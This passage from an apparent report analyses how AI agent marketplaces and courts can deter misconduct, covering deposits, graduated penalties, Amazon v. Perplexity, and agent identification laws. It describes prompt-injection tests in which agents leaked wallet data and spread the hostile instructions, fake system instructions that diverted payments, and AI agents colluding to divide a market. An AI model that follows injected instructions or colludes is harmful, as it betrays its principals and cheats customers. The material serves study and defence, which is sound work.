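compared with 1 under full cooperation. When 10% of players leave each period, the loss is about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better when there are many players and a few of them make mistakes. A marketplace with free identities can't welcome newcomers fully and also deter cheats from becoming newcomers.

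Dues take milder forms in real markets, such as lower prices for a new seller's goods or a wait before a new buyer's order ships. A low spending cap on unverified agents has a similar effect. In the model, both dues and caps are wasteful, but caps waste more because nobody gains from a trade that a cap prevents, while established players gain part of what newcomers lose in dues. The comparison leaves out the main purpose of a cap, which is to limit what a dishonest newcomer can steal.

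An entry fee avoids the bad treatment, but a fee high enough to deter a wealthy cheat may shut out an honest person with little money. A deposit is fairer, since honest operators get it back, but Friedman and Resnick point out that someone must decide who forfeits it. They prefer names that each person can obtain only once, much like the one-per-person credentials that could limit Sybil attacks. With such names, cooperation in their model returns to almost its full level, and nobody has to reveal who they are.

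Newcomers can avoid their dues by faking a record. According to *AgentValve* (2026), reviewers in the ERC-8004 agent registries on Ethereum rarely declare evidence that they dealt with the agent, and manipulating a score costs very little. If false reviews can rebuild a reputation within a day, *e* is little more than the price of the reviews. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) recommends linking each piece of feedback to an interaction that others can verify. It also suggests having reviewers put up a stake that they lose if their feedback is successfully disputed, or weighting feedback in proportion to the payments behind it.

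### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit of fixed size becomes too small to deter theft as an agent's business grows. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles customers' money. A better reputation brings the agent more business, which makes the reputation more valuable but also increases the amount the agent could steal.

In a hypothetical example, an agent earns a 5% fee on the money it handles in a period, could steal 80% of that money, and would have to spend $200 to start again if it did. When it handles $100, stealing brings in $80 but costs $205, including the $5 fee it would have earned. If it is reliable for long enough to attract $10,000, stealing brings in $8,000 and costs $700, so the agent now has a financial incentive to steal.

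Gatta and colleagues therefore set the deposit as a share of the money handled. Suppose tying up a deposit costs the agent 1% of it each period. If we compare payoffs for a single period only, the deposit would have to be about $7,400 to make theft unattractive when the agent handles $10,000. The more the agent values its future business, the smaller the deposit needs to be. A $7,400 deposit costs an honest agent $74 per period, or 15% of its fee. Gatta and colleagues note that this cost makes honest work less attractive and can reduce the quality an agent chooses to provide. The marketplace could reduce the burden by paying interest on deposits.

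An operator must also be unable to withdraw its deposit before buyers discover the fraud. In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026), the deposit stays locked for a set time after a withdrawal request, and a penalised provider cannot work until it has topped up its deposit. If buyers take up to 30 days to notice a fake handbag, a seven-day lock is too short.

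### A written ban compared with enforced penalties

Deposits and fines work only if the agents, or the people who build them, respond to them. The most direct evidence comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI agents would stop dividing a market among themselves. The test used a *Cournot market*, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

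Two agents that could not communicate each ran a firm that could make two products. The experiment replicates an earlier study in which each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its competitor. In that study, the price of each product started at $100 and fell by 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms made. If the firms compete, each makes some of both products, the price settles at $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. If each firm makes only the product it can make for $40, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about $356 more per round, and customers pay higher prices.

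Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, software checked each round's output for signs of collusion and applied published penalties, starting with a warning, then fines, then temporary suspension. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm could regain good standing, and each agent was notified of its status every round.

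The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using six combinations of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market became compared with normal competition.

| Condition | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
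| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban barely changed the average grade, and the grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two firms run by GPT-5 Mini. Enforced penalties lowered the grade for all six combinations. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times. It blocked 244 other suspensions because the suspicious behaviour had not lasted long enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a condition like the one for removal: the chance of a penalty times its size must be at least the profit from colluding. With the earlier study's numbers, a first-level fine takes $630 of the $1,800. Collusion then becomes unprofitable once the software fines a firm in more than about 56% of rounds.

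Enforcement clearly changed the agents' behaviour, but the experiment may overstate how much collusion it prevented. The software checked for specialisation and concentration, and the researchers graded the outcome on the same two measures, so an agent that learned to stay under the limits would have improved its grade whatever its intentions. The agents facing penalties also received a status notice every round, while the written ban never changed, so part of the effect may come from the reminders. The firms also had no way to leave and return under another name. In an open marketplace, the operator could abandon a fined agent, and the fine would go unpaid unless the marketplace already held the money.

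Collusion is also harder to detect than this design suggests. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how each firm would react if the other undercut it, which prices alone can't reveal. High prices can arise without anyone enforcing them. A marketplace that fines sellers because their prices look coordinated will sometimes fine sellers who did not collude.

### Penalties that fall on honest agents

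Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence as well as being unfair, because an operator that may lose its deposit anyway has less reason to behave. If *w* is the chance that an honest operator receives a penalty, what deters cheating is the difference between *p* and *w*:

(*p* − *w*) × (min(*V*, *e*) + *D*) > *g*

In the earlier example, the deposit had to exceed $38. If honest operators have a 10% chance of being wrongly penalised, it has to exceed $48. Each honest operator can then expect to lose $5, counting both the deposit and the cost of a new identity.

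Appeals reduce that loss if they overturn wrongful penalties more often than deserved ones. Suppose they overturn 80% of wrongful penalties and 10% of deserved ones. The chance of a lasting penalty falls from 10% to 2% for honest operators and from 50% to 45% for cheats. The deposit then has to exceed only $44.50, and an honest operator's expected loss drops to 93 cents. In this example, appeals lower the deposit needed to deter cheating, even though they let some guilty operators off. They would raise it if they overturned both kinds of penalty equally often.

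As with bot detection, a larger share of removals are mistakes when bad agents are rare. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, where half the agents are bad, a mechanism that removed 60% of bad agents and 20% of good ones would remove three bad agents for every good one. If only 5% of agents were bad, 86% of the removed agents would be good, though fewer bad agents would also file fewer malicious reports. Even so, a marketplace shouldn't copy removal rules from these simulations without adding some form of review.

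Ye and Steinhardt propose having a cheap model filter reports and a more expensive judge decide the difficult ones. An operator can contest a decision only if it knows which norm its agent allegedly broke, in which transaction, and on what evidence. The marketplace may have to hide the reporter's name to prevent retaliation, but it can usually disclose the transaction record. During an appeal, the marketplace should freeze a deposit instead of spending it. Some systems use smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that take the deposit automatically. Automatic enforcement makes the threat of a penalty credible, but a mistaken penalty also takes effect at once unless the program includes a delay.

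Charging agents to file complaints can discourage victims as well as false accusers. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market in which 18 AI agents produced and traded goods, and gradually added agents that always cheated. In one version, a victim could pay 1 point to file a complaint with a court. A guilty agent paid 5 points, of which the victim received 3, and a false complaint cost the complainant another 2. Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned an average of 852 points each, compared with 1,209 in a market with no court.

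Ng and Shen say that the filing fee and the risk of a fine discouraged agents from complaining, so cheats rarely faced a penalty. This can explain why the court did little good but not why it did harm, since an unused court should leave the market unchanged. The agents with a court were already far behind those without one in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so chance may account for part of the gap. Instead of charging a filing fee, it is safer to make the first complaint free and give less weight to later complaints from anyone who has filed false ones, as EscRepVote does.

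The best version in this simulation prevented cheating instead of penalising it. A neutral program carried out both sides of a trade if both agents asked it to, and honest agents earned 1,556 points.

### Penalties that increase with each offence

*Graduated sanctions* start small and increase if violations continue. The economist and political scientist Elinor Ostrom found them in communities that had managed shared resources successfully. Starting small limits the harm from a wrongful first penalty and gives an operator time to fix a fault it didn't know about. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which designs rules for a shared knowledge base that agents write, starts with warnings, followed by lower request limits, suspended privileges, and finally a ban. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) includes other penalties short of a ban, such as cutting off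 an agent's communication channels or access to certain tools.

Ng and Shen also tested such a ladder. An agent received a warning if, for example, it cheated in more than 40% of its trades over five rounds. Fines of 2, 4 and 6 points followed, then a three-round suspension, and two clean rounds moved the agent back down. Honest agents earned 1,288 points, about 7% more than with no mechanism. A difference that small could easily be chance in a single run, but the ladder did far better than the court.

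Cheap identities let operators avoid escalating penalties. Suppose the first penalty is only a warning, and an operator replaces its agent whenever it gets one. If each violation has a 50% chance of detection, the agent commits two on average before the warning arrives. If each violation earns $20, every $2 identity brings in $40, and the operator never reaches the first fine. An initial warning therefore suits operators that the marketplace can recognise if they return. Unknown operators should get the same leniency only after paying a deposit or while trading under a low cap.

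A marketplace could also take a larger share of the deposit from agents with suspicious records. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) sets a minimum share and increases it with the estimated probability that the operator is a cheat. Newcomers start with an estimate above zero, which makes returning under a new name less attractive. However, honest newcomers' maximum expected loss from mistaken penalties rises in proportion to that initial estimate.

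Penalties also deter only if someone compares them with the gain from breaking the rules. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents competed for points by posting content, some of it harmful, and moderation removed some of their posts. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. Yet after a removal, the agents chose harmful content 63.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% after a round without one. The penalties evidently didn't lead them to stop, but this doesn't prove that the penalties provoked them, because the agents that posted the most harmful content also tended to lose the most posts.

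Penalties can deter an operator even if they can't deter its agent, provided that the operator notices them and can change the agent. The marketplace should therefore send each warning to the operator as well as the agent. *Deliberative Curation* treats sanctions as containment when an agent has no memory or its operator doesn't respond. A lower request limit reduces the harm such an agent can do each hour even if nobody learns from it, but repeating a warning to an operator that never answers prevents no harm. For these agents, the marketplace should set the size of a penalty by how much harm it prevents while it lasts.

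## Holding users and companies legally responsible

A marketplace can penalize an operator only through what it holds, such as a deposit. A court can take the operator's other assets or order a company to change its product. But software has no money and no legal standing, so anyone taking legal action over an agent's conduct has to choose a person or company to sue and show why that defendant should be held responsible for what the agent did.

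### Four possible defendants

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy one $90 blender and the agent orders ten. The shop ships all ten and won't take back the extra nine, so someone has to pay the additional $810.

The *user* is usually the easiest party to find, because the order came from the user's account. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The shop can therefore argue that the user bought ten blenders. The user can reply that the order was a mistake, and this defence is stronger if the shop had reason to suspect one.

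The *agent vendor* is the company that supplies the agent, as Meta supplies Muse. The shopper could claim that the agent was defective or that the vendor's advertising was misleading, though the vendor's contract may limit what the shopper can recover. The shop has no contract with the vendor. It could sue for negligence, but US courts often reject such claims between strangers when the only loss is financial.

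Users can also sue a vendor under privacy law. On 27 November 2026 two Californians filed a proposed class action against Perplexity over Comet, the browser that contains its shopping agent. They allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of each page they visited, even after they switched off its access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that they are seeking $5,000 per violation under California law. The court has not ruled on the claims.

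A *deploying business* uses an agent to deal with its own customers. The case against it is the simplest, because the customer was dealing with the business all along. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions the best-known example, in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

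The *model provider* is the furthest from the transaction and usually has no contract with the shop or the shopper. Its legal exposure is growing in the EU, where a new product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and can make the maker of a defective component liable. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help with unwanted purchases.

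### How Amazon came to sue Perplexity

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading case on whether the user or the vendor is legally responsible for an agent's visit to a website. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got past it within 24 hours, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity also declined to label the agent's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

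Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It also lets a victim sue if the losses total at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a *preliminary injunction*, an order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*). She relied on a 2016 appeals court ruling against Power Ventures, a social network that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The court held that Power also needed Facebook's consent once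 Facebook told it to stop.

Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and, according to Jones Day, ordered it to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect.

### Why the appeals court lifted the injunction

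Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction on 4 August. Their decision depended on how Comet's agent, which they call the Assistant, moves through a website:

1. The user tells the Assistant what to find.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
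4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
5. The Assistant follows the instruction in the browser, and the browser sends Amazon the next request.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that "access" means entering a computer system or a part of one, and by that definition Perplexity's own computers did not access Amazon's systems.

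Amazon argued that Perplexity accessed Amazon's servers through the Assistant, because Perplexity's servers direct each step. The judges answered that the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and concluded that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They held that the shopper was the person using the tool, and that Perplexity did not access Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

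The CFAA is a criminal law, so the judges resolved its ambiguities against liability. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, although the state law defines access more broadly.

SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had said the Assistant gave customers a worse shopping experience, but the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited, and concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

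This reasoning is weakest where it moves from calling the Assistant "a tool" to calling it "the user's tool". The definition of "whoever" that the judges cite includes companies, so Perplexity can be a person under the statute even though the Assistant can't. The shopper started each task, but Perplexity chose each click, and the judges don't fully explain why starting the task should count for more. The California law also covers anyone who *causes* a computer to be accessed, which seems to describe a company that sends the instructions.

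### Agents that run in the vendor's cloud

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the evidence so far, and wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists questions the judges left open, including whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, and whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws.

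They also left open whether a vendor with more control over its agent could itself be gaining access. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* advises that agents carry more risk if they don't go through the user's computer. ChatGPT agent and Muse work this way. Muse's requests come from Meta's data centre, so Meta could not use Perplexity's best argument. A shop would still have to prove the rest of its claim, including that Meta lacked authorisation.

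An errand should arguably not become a crime just because the agent runs in a data centre rather than on a laptop. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) proposes that a vendor should share the user's right of access when its agent is carrying out the user's request, but lose that protection if it uses the session for a project of its own. Under this test, Meta could use a shopper's login to buy the shopper a kettle but not to collect prices for its advertising business.

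Wu's test fits the purpose of an anti-hacking law better than a test based on the server's location, but it is harder to apply because a shop sees the requests and not the instruction that led to them. Wu replies that the shop can examine the requests and get the rest through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over evidence. That helps a company the size of Amazon much more than it helps a small shop, which may not be able to afford to reach that stage.

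### Amazon's second attempt

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

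At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December Eslinger reported that the judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but would let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads.

The August ruling depended on who contacts Amazon, so the distinction between devices would make sense if the mobile version relies more on Perplexity's servers. The judge has only allowed these claims to continue, and Amazon still has to prove them.

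### What terms of service can do

In a footnote, the appeals judges said their ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. A shop can close the account of a customer who uses a forbidden agent, or sue the customer for breach of contract. Closing an account is cheap and quick, but the shop loses a customer who may have used the agent only for an ordinary purchase. Wu found no sign in the court record that Amazon had closed anyone's account for using the Assistant.

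Suing customers is even less attractive. If an agent's visit costs the shop $3 in lost advertising, a lawsuit isn't worth bringing. The shop would also need to prove what the customer told the agent to do. HaystackID, a company that handles evidence for lawsuits, points out that the vendor may hold much of this evidence, and that a customer's duty to preserve evidence doesn't stop the vendor from deleting its logs on schedule. A shop that expects a dispute should save its own records and immediately ask the vendor in writing to keep its logs.

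The main weakness of terms of service is that they normally bind only the customer. A shop can try to reach the vendor in several ways:

- **The vendor's own accounts.** A vendor whose staff open accounts, perhaps to test the agent, may have accepted the terms itself. In 2022 a court found that hiQ, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. hiQ then agreed to a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban, even though it had earlier persuaded the Ninth Circuit that scraping public pages was not hacking.
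- **Interference with a contract.** The shop can claim that the vendor knew of the terms and deliberately led customers to break them. A letter like Amazon's to Perplexity helps to prove knowledge.
- **Trespass to chattels.** This old tort covers interference with someone's property, including a server. In California the owner has to show that the visits damaged or impaired the computer, which an agent that opens ten pages won't do.
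- **Circumvention.** US copyright law prohibits breaking some technical locks, but the lock has to protect a copyrighted work, and a rule against shopping agents may not.

In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG on several legal theories. As he understands the facts, RMG supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and helped them avoid blocks. The case suggests that a shop can hold a toolmaker legally responsible without relying only on the customer's contract. But Goldman warns that if every website can enforce its own conditions on visitors, people may break the law without knowing it.

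### Control of the store or choice of tools

Amazon's first argument for control is security. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) said that Comet was vulnerable to attacks that hijack its agent, and that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Amazon also said that Perplexity, by hiding the agent, interfered with Amazon's efforts to manage those risks. Perplexity responded that login details stay on the user's computer, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

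Amazon also argues that a business should decide whether to deal with an intermediary. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon says should respect a restaurant's decision on whether to take part.

Perplexity replied on its blog that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", as quoted by Customer Experience Dive. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, supported Perplexity in court with the American Civil Liberties Union. The institute argues that computer crime laws shouldn't penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information, and that journalists and researchers who study platforms need such tools. The digital rights group EFF says large companies often use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to intimidate developers, including some who only build new ways to reach a website.

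Both comparisons are imperfect. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's food to the public, whereas a shopping agent logs in for one account holder, as a relative might. But unlike a relative, a popular agent holds the passwords of millions of customers, and a flaw in it could expose them all at once. This security risk is a good reason to require agents to identify themselves, but a weaker reason to refuse them all. Amazon's objection about the shopping experience is an even weaker reason, because customers who dislike the results can stop using the agent.

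### Agency law as a specification

*Agency law* governs people who act for others, such as estate agents or employees who sign contracts. It determines when the person they act for, called the principal, is responsible for what they did, and it requires them to be loyal to the principal. Wu uses it to decide whom a program was acting for. Desai and Riedl think courts shouldn't apply it directly to software, because a program doesn't respond to incentives and penalties as a human agent does. They instead treat it as a specification that lists harms engineers should design against.

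One of those harms is an agent that exceeds its authority. A human buyer with a $100 budget can spend $300 and face the consequences later. Desai and Riedl note that software usually acts through an *API*, an interface that accepts only certain requests, so a payment API can reject the $300 order. Another harm is disloyalty. A human agent who took commission from one seller would have to tell the principal, but Desai and Riedl find that computer scientists leave loyalty and conflicts of interest out of their thinking about agents. They want developers to train models to respect these duties. They also want agents to explain their actions, including before they act, so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes.

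This would suit a vendor that wants its agent to behave well. It helps a marketplace much less with agents outside its protocol, because an agent that uses a browser can avoid the shop's API, and a vendor that earns secret commissions does not want to train its agent to stop seeking them. Such a vendor would need outside pressure, perhaps from a court that treated the duties as a standard of reasonable design.

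### Laws that require identification or registration

Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves comes from its own Conditions of Use. Existing statutes on identification mostly protect people from being fooled by software, or make sellers traceable.

| Law | Duty | In force since | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot disclosure law | Nobody may use a bot to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | July 2019 | $2,500 per violation |
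| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses generative or high-impact AI | January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| US INFORM Consumers Act | Marketplaces must collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of high-volume sellers | June 2023 | More than $50,000 per violation |
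| EU Digital Services Act, Article 30 | Marketplaces must obtain traders' names, addresses and payment details and try to check them | February 2024 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| China's E-Commerce Law | Most online sellers must register as businesses, and platforms must verify who they are | January 2019 | 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a platform that fails to verify |

None of these six laws requires a shopping agent to identify itself to a shop's server. Article 50 applies if the agent sends messages to a human seller in the EU, but not if another program reads them. AB 410, a 2025 California bill, proposed that bots disclose what they are when they first contact a person, so it wouldn't cover an agent that only loads pages either.

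Agents that sell are easier to cover, because the business behind a listing must register whether or not it uses AI. But the US law applies only to sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a year, so a fraudster could avoid it by spreading sales over several accounts. India's planned payment protocol would register the agents themselves, but its operator has paused the launch.

### Should the law compel participation?

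A government could go further and require every agent to join a common protocol. The best argument for this is that voluntary benefits don't attract the operators who profit most from breaking the rules. In the invented marketplace with 100 operators, the last five would join only if staying out cost them at least $134 a month. If regulators caught 1% of the outsiders each month, a $13,400 fine would cost each outsider that much on average. A court can collect such a fine from a company that never agreed to pay it, but few marketplaces could.

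Making the protocol compulsory also makes violations easier to prove. Showing that an agent deceived a buyer may take weeks of investigation, whereas a missing signature is obvious once someone knows that the visitor was an agent. Everyone also has to join at the same time, so nobody has to go first.

US telephone regulation is a useful precedent. Deceptive callers used to display false numbers freely. Under a 2019 law, regulators required large phone companies to sign caller ID information by the end of June 2021, using a protocol called STIR/SHAKEN. Companies must also list their measures against illegal automated calls in a database, and other companies must refuse traffic from any company not listed there. In August 2025, regulators removed more than 1,200 companies from the database.

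The number of automated calls did not fall afterward. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion of them in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024. Some of these were legitimate, such as appointment reminders, and there might have been more without the rule. Older parts of the phone network can't carry the signatures, and a valid signature only shows where a call came from. The rule made it easier to hold phone companies accountable, but it did not stop callers who used a real number to cheat people.

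An equivalent rule for agents would be harder to enforce. Phone calls have to pass through phone companies, which regulators can find and fine, but an agent in an ordinary browser needs no such company. Like shops, regulators would have trouble telling undeclared agents from people, and they could fine an innocent person by mistake, whereas a shop would only block that person from a page.

Requiring agents to identify themselves could also hurt those that behave well. Web Bot Auth is still a draft, and a law that named it could lock in its current flaws. Small developers and people who run their own agents would have to bear the costs and loss of privacy that come with signing. If shops are allowed to refuse every agent that identifies itself, as Amazon does in its robots.txt, a duty to identify would amount to a ban on shopping agents.

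A narrower law would avoid most of these problems. It could require companies that supply agents to the public to make them recognisable, in any format that sites can verify, and exempt people who run an agent for themselves. In return, large shops would have to give a reason for refusing an agent that complies. The law could also prohibit anyone from disguising an agent to get past a block or a purchase limit. A similar US law for tickets, the BOTS Act of 2016, makes it illegal to get around the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce their limits, and it does not require anyone to join a protocol.

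### Defendants the law can hardly reach

The BOTS Act also shows that a large penalty may bring in little money. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed, against three ticket brokers in New York. The penalties came to $31 million, but the brokers couldn't pay that much and settled for $3.7 million, about 12% of it. If a defendant has only $5,000, a $1 million fine deters them no more than a $5,000 fine would. Criminal penalties can still deter such a person, but prosecutors are unlikely to spend much time on a case involving a few fake handbags.

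A court can often hear a case against a foreign company that does business in its country. In December 2026 a New York judge largely refused to release Oxylabs from a lawsuit in which Reddit accuses it of scraping, and did not excuse the company for being based in Lithuania, according to *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (Koenig, 2026). But if a defendant has no assets in the country where it loses, the plaintiff has to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. The EU reduces this problem for online platforms by requiring those based elsewhere to appoint a legal representative in the EU, who can be liable for their breaches. A government could require the same of agent vendors, though only those that want to serve its residents openly would comply.

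In US courts, a victim who doesn't know whom to sue can file a case against unnamed defendants, then ask for orders that make hosting companies and payment firms identify their customers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unknown people, alleging that they used stolen login details to get around the safety controls on its AI services and sold access to others. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. By February 2025 Microsoft had named four of the defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, but a buyer who has lost $80 can't pay for a similar investigation.

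An agent may also outlast the person behind it. Suppose someone rents a server under a false name, gives an agent a wallet of stablecoins to pay the bills, and then dies. A court could order the host to shut down the server and order the coins' issuer to freeze the wallet. But if the agent has cheated buyers out of $4,000 and the wallet holds $40, the buyers can recover at most 1% of their losses.

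## Limiting losses and measuring whether enforcement works

When buyers can recover only 1% of what they lost, they are better off limiting their losses beforehand. Anyone who deals with unknown agents can do this without the other side's agreement, by restricting what their own agent can do and whom it deals with. Some harm will still occur, and a marketplace has to measure it to know whether its enforcement is working.

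### Two strategies for dealing with strangers

Reid and colleagues describe two strategies for an organisation that sends an agent into an open environment, and they lead to opposite designs.

An owner can limit losses by giving an agent a narrow job and only the tools that the job requires, so that even a completely deceived agent can do little damage. For example, a shop might use an agent to help customers choose from its catalogue. If the agent has no way to issue refunds, a stranger's agent can't talk it into issuing one.

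The other strategy keeps a general-purpose agent but requires it to use infrastructure its owner trusts, such as an identity registry, and to follow a written policy. The policy states which counterparties the agent may deal with, how much it may risk, what it must verify first, and when it must withdraw. A small retailer's policy might allow purchases of up to $50 from unknown sellers and $500 from sellers with a verified company name, and require the agent to end any deal in which the seller changes its bank details.

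A counterparty whose identity is known can still be dishonest, and Reid and colleagues describe today's shared identity and reputation systems as largely immature. For most owners, restricting what the agent can do is the better choice for now, because it doesn't depend on systems that others have yet to build. But restrictions make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that may buy only from a fixed list of shops will miss cheaper shops that aren't on the list.

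### Controls in the agent's own software

Suppose a café owner sends an agent to buy ten chairs from a seller it has never dealt with. The agent needs permission to request quotes and place one order for delivery to the café. It doesn't need to read the owner's email or change the delivery address, so the owner shouldn't let it.

The owner can also require structured messages. The agent's software then accepts a quote only as a form with fields for the item, price, quantity and delivery date. This leaves a seller nowhere to write "send the deposit to this account first", though it can still lie about the chairs in the form.

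Spending and rate limits restrict the damage if the agent accepts a bad quote. The owner might allow $600 in total, one order, and 20 messages to each seller. Ordinary software outside the AI model should enforce these limits, so nothing the seller writes can change them.

Some text will still reach the model, including product descriptions and output from tools on other companies' servers. Reid and colleagues recommend treating it all as untrusted data. The software removes or quarantines anything that looks like an instruction and keeps a log. To protect private information, it can keep separate notes for each seller, so that one seller's quote doesn't leak to another. It can also give the model placeholders for names and addresses, as Muse does for passwords, and send the real values only to recipients entitled to see them.

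Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each working for a person, posted messages and traded. The researchers sent one agent an invitation to a "relay game", with instructions to fetch its principal's private wallet data, send the data back, and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group did so. The message circulated for over twelve minutes, used more than 100 model calls at the victims' expense, and stopped only when the agents reached their limits on actions. The limits came too late to protect the data, which the agents could not have leaked without access to the wallets.

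Owners can test these controls in two ways. A tester can pose as a counterparty and try to deceive the agent, or take the place of the agent's model and try to break out of the agent's restrictions. The second test is more demanding because it shows how much damage the agent could do if an attacker controlled it completely.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

How much an owner needs these controls depends on how well agents judge strangers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market. Some agents shopped for customers, and others sold for Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as parking. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. The researchers used two market sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the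 other with 100 customers and 300 businesses, and ran each experiment five times.

Researchers tested manipulation by adding false material to business descriptions: fake awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at competitors, and text disguised as system instructions to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the most forceful fake instructions. With GPT-4o and two small open models, fake instructions often diverted every payment to the manipulator.

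Agents that resisted manipulation could still shop carelessly. Every model strongly favoured the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o chose it every time in some conditions. Even in its least biased result, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

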